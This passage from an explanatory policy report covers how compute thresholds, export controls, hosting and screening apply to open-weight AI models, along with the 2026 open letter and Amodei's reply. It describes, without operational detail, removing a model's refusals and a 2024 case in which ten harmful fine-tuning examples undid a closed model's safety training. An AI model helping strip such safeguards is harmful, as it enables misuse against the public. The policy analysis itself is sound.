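None of the three state laws imposes any duties on small groups. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), though few of them could spend $210 million on one training run. The Illinois row follows the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law.

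Training a model that reaches even the lowest EU threshold costs several times what a small group can spend. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a team that crossed it and published its model under a free licence would be exempt from most of the paperwork, but would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of a model above the 10^25 threshold therefore has the same duties as one that keeps them private, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it. The EU's rules are most likely to affect small groups by changing what companies publish.

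### A student with a 32-billion-parameter model

Suppose a student downloads a 32-billion-parameter model and teaches it to write better Welsh. The company that published it had trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with its Qwen2.5 models, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The student has 10 million tokens of Welsh text and goes through them three times. To fit the job on a gaming card, she stores the model at 4 bits per parameter and trains only a small add-on file. By the usual rule, her run takes at most

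6 × 32 billion parameters × 30 million tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10^18 operations

At 50 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 32 hours.

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 200,000 times the student's run, and her card would need 730 years to reach it. According to the law firm Freshfields, if she doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, which would still take her card 21 years. To count as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, she would have to use more than 10^26 operations herself. Even if the company's training counted as hers, the total would be under 4% of that.

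Now suppose she removes the model's refusals instead and posts the result online. This takes less data, so she is even further below every threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing. It cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, undid its safety training. The blind spot therefore includes closed models that customers can fine-tune, although OpenAI can close a customer's account.

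The company that published her base model may also have few duties, because training the model took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 5 × 10^24 operations, is also below the EU threshold and used a twentieth of the compute in the states' threshold.

### Why not lower the lines?

A law would need a threshold of around 5 × 10^18 operations to cover the student's run. The experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017 used several times as much computing as she did, on a single machine. A law with that threshold would cover much of what universities and small companies do with language models, and nobody could enforce it without monitoring home computers. It would also cover routine business, since Puri's comparison of workloads showed that some ordinary uses take more computing than a propaganda campaign.

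A smaller cut to the threshold would have a similar problem. The European Commission first proposed a threshold below 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, but raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits doing research. The Stack reports that even at the current threshold, Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models that qualify and another 126 that might. The Commission also gives examples of models that take 10^24 operations to train but are excluded because their use is narrow, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather. A law based on compute alone would include them.

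Leaving the compute thresholds unchanged also has drawbacks, because they will cover more and more models while missing some dangerous ones that companies have trained with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. More companies will also cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now.

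California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027. But the bill's text in AGORA directs the department to keep them focused on frontier AI, which could mean raising the threshold for coverage.

The first version of New York's frontier AI act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. That rule would have applied to some companies that copy leading developers' models, but not to small groups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul found the first version not specific enough and signed amendments in March 2026. The amended act has no distillation clause.

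### Before the weights are public

A company has full control of a model only until it publishes the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that the decision to publish rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standard. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. If only one developer holds back a model, small groups can get an equally good one as soon as another developer publishes it.

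Mandatory testing would apply the same standard to every developer under a government's authority. The tests would have to cover what small groups could do with the weights, so testers would need to remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did. Testing can't fully predict later improvements, such as the hacking skills that GLM-5.2 gained from two months of further training. If a foreign company doesn't cooperate, a government can't test its model until the weights are published.

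Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data also has to happen before release, and it is one of the few safeguards that still partly work after the model is published.

### After publication

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove harmful models, respond to complaints and make models stripped of their safeguards harder to find. These measures mostly hinder people who couldn't make such a model themselves. A site has to find the harmful files first, and Gomes reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models in 2025. Sites also can't delete copies people have already downloaded, or stop them from moving banned files to another site, as Civitai's users did.

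Cloud providers have more influence over server-class models, because most small groups would have to rent the chips for a model as large as Kimi K3. The provider can check who is paying, refuse suspicious customers and keep records for the police. Telling what a customer is doing is much harder, because someone removing a model's refusals could place much the same order as the researchers who trained s1-32B.

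Gomes proposes building some controls into chips, so that a chip could prove what kind of job it is running and limit jobs that lack such proof. This would take years to have much effect, because older chips without the feature would stay in use. He acknowledges that it also raises privacy problems. Neither cloud providers nor features in future chips can limit what runs on the student's gaming card.

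### Export controls

The US government can restrict a closed model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same order would not have affected weights that people had already downloaded.

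Export controls on chips can slow the companies that publish weights, but smuggling weakens those controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold in under two months.

The largest change for small groups could come from China, which produces many of the strongest open models. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI, including models that take 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the consultation runs until November 15 and that online services would stay exempt.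 Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit. If the final rules require approval before a company publishes such weights abroad, small groups elsewhere may lose access to the strongest new server-class models. Models small enough to run on a gaming card would be well below the size limit, and models already published could not be recalled.

### Stopping the harm itself

Some controls work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This screening doesn't help against chemical weapons or against someone who can get a pathogen another way, and in the United States it has long been largely voluntary. Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that protein-design software could disguise known toxins from screening programs.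 After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the disguised versions most likely to work as toxins.

Criminal law applies directly to small groups. Someone who extorts money from a hospital commits the same crime whether they use a downloaded model or a closed one. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But prosecution usually comes after the harm, and it does little to deter attackers who are abroad or expect to die. Civil liability mainly affects businesses and has little effect on non-commercial misuse. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, covers companies that deploy a modified model.

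### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that governments shouldn't rely on keeping AI capabilities away from people indefinitely. As costs fall, more people can use a capability, and controlling all of them requires increasingly intrusive measures. But at first, only a few rich developers have a new capability. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare. The lag measured earlier gives a rough estimate of how long this buffer lasts.

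If the buffer lasts six months, a hospital group that needs 12 months to replace its most vulnerable systems is still exposed for six months. Withholding weights, guarding them against theft and hindering distillation can lengthen the buffer, but these measures help only if the hospital group uses the extra time. The risk may last much longer if nobody pays to replace the systems.

Defenders also have to know that the buffer has begun. Laws aimed at large developers can help, even though they don't apply to small groups. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a frontier model, so others can learn what open models may soon be able to do. Developers send summaries about models they use only internally to a state office in confidence, so hospitals and software companies don't get the same warning.

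The buffer is least reassuring for biology. Software companies can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but developing a vaccine and protecting a population take much longer. That work would have to start before any model has the dangerous ability.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open models, technology companies published an open letter against such restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The list of signatories grew from 25 at the start (The News International, *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*) to 77 three days later (PPC Land) and 235 on August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter itself, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American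 AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 by August 3. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic is not on the list.

The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede publishing weights carries "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't recall them or easily trace modified versions. But they say defenders need models as strong as the attackers', outsiders can find faults in models they are free to examine, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask for public investment in computing and datasets, and want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique while acting against unlawful copying.

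Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Anthropic). He considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. His second fear is misuse, where he thinks open models may pose more risk than closed ones. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

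Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- acting against large-scale distillation;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker ones from start-ups and universities exempt.

He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

Despite their public argument, both sides oppose a blanket ban and accept targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants tests to settle the question before release. The signatories also support testing, but want restrictions tied to "real and demonstrated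 harms". That standard suits closed models better, because a developer can withdraw one after the first serious harm. Once published weights have caused demonstrated harm, it may be too late to act.

Both sides also have money at stake. Many signatories sell access to open models or want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on their own prices. A company can lobby for restrictions and still oppose a complete ban, but the lobbying makes Amodei's assurance less comforting to companies that depend on those models. The White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to banning them all.

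### Freedom and displaced risk

For some supporters of open weights, privacy matters more than price. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a closed service, the company can read her questions, and her government can demand the records or steal them. She may also lack a bank card the company accepts. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants they need.

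No technical rule can deny privacy to fraudsters while preserving it for dissidents hiding from the police. Restricting open weights would therefore also harm people with good reasons to avoid being watched, especially under the worst governments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the harm government restrictions would do to liberty and innovation is a greater danger at present than the models' security risks. That view is easier to defend for today's small models than for future ones that could help someone make a biological weapon.

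Gomes argues that restriction can also reduce safety. If people can't get open models legally and have no good alternative, he expects them to turn to smuggled chips, foreign services and informal copies, which nobody can monitor for abuse. Most countries can't train leading models themselves, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, so restrictions would leave other countries more dependent on a few American and Chinese companies. This would also strengthen the exclusive control that worries people who fear an AI-enabled coup.

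His evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm. Besides chip smuggling, he cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Most of those employees presumably wanted to finish their work, so the survey is weak evidence about criminals. The argument is also stronger against banning the use of published models than against testing models before publication. People can still share published files after a ban, but they can't copy a model whose weights never left the developer.

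American developers want legal permission to cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute believes a narrow range of models could meet both requirements. That range may be very narrow when the risk is hacking, because an open model that programmers prefer to GLM-5.3 would probably be at least as useful to attackers.
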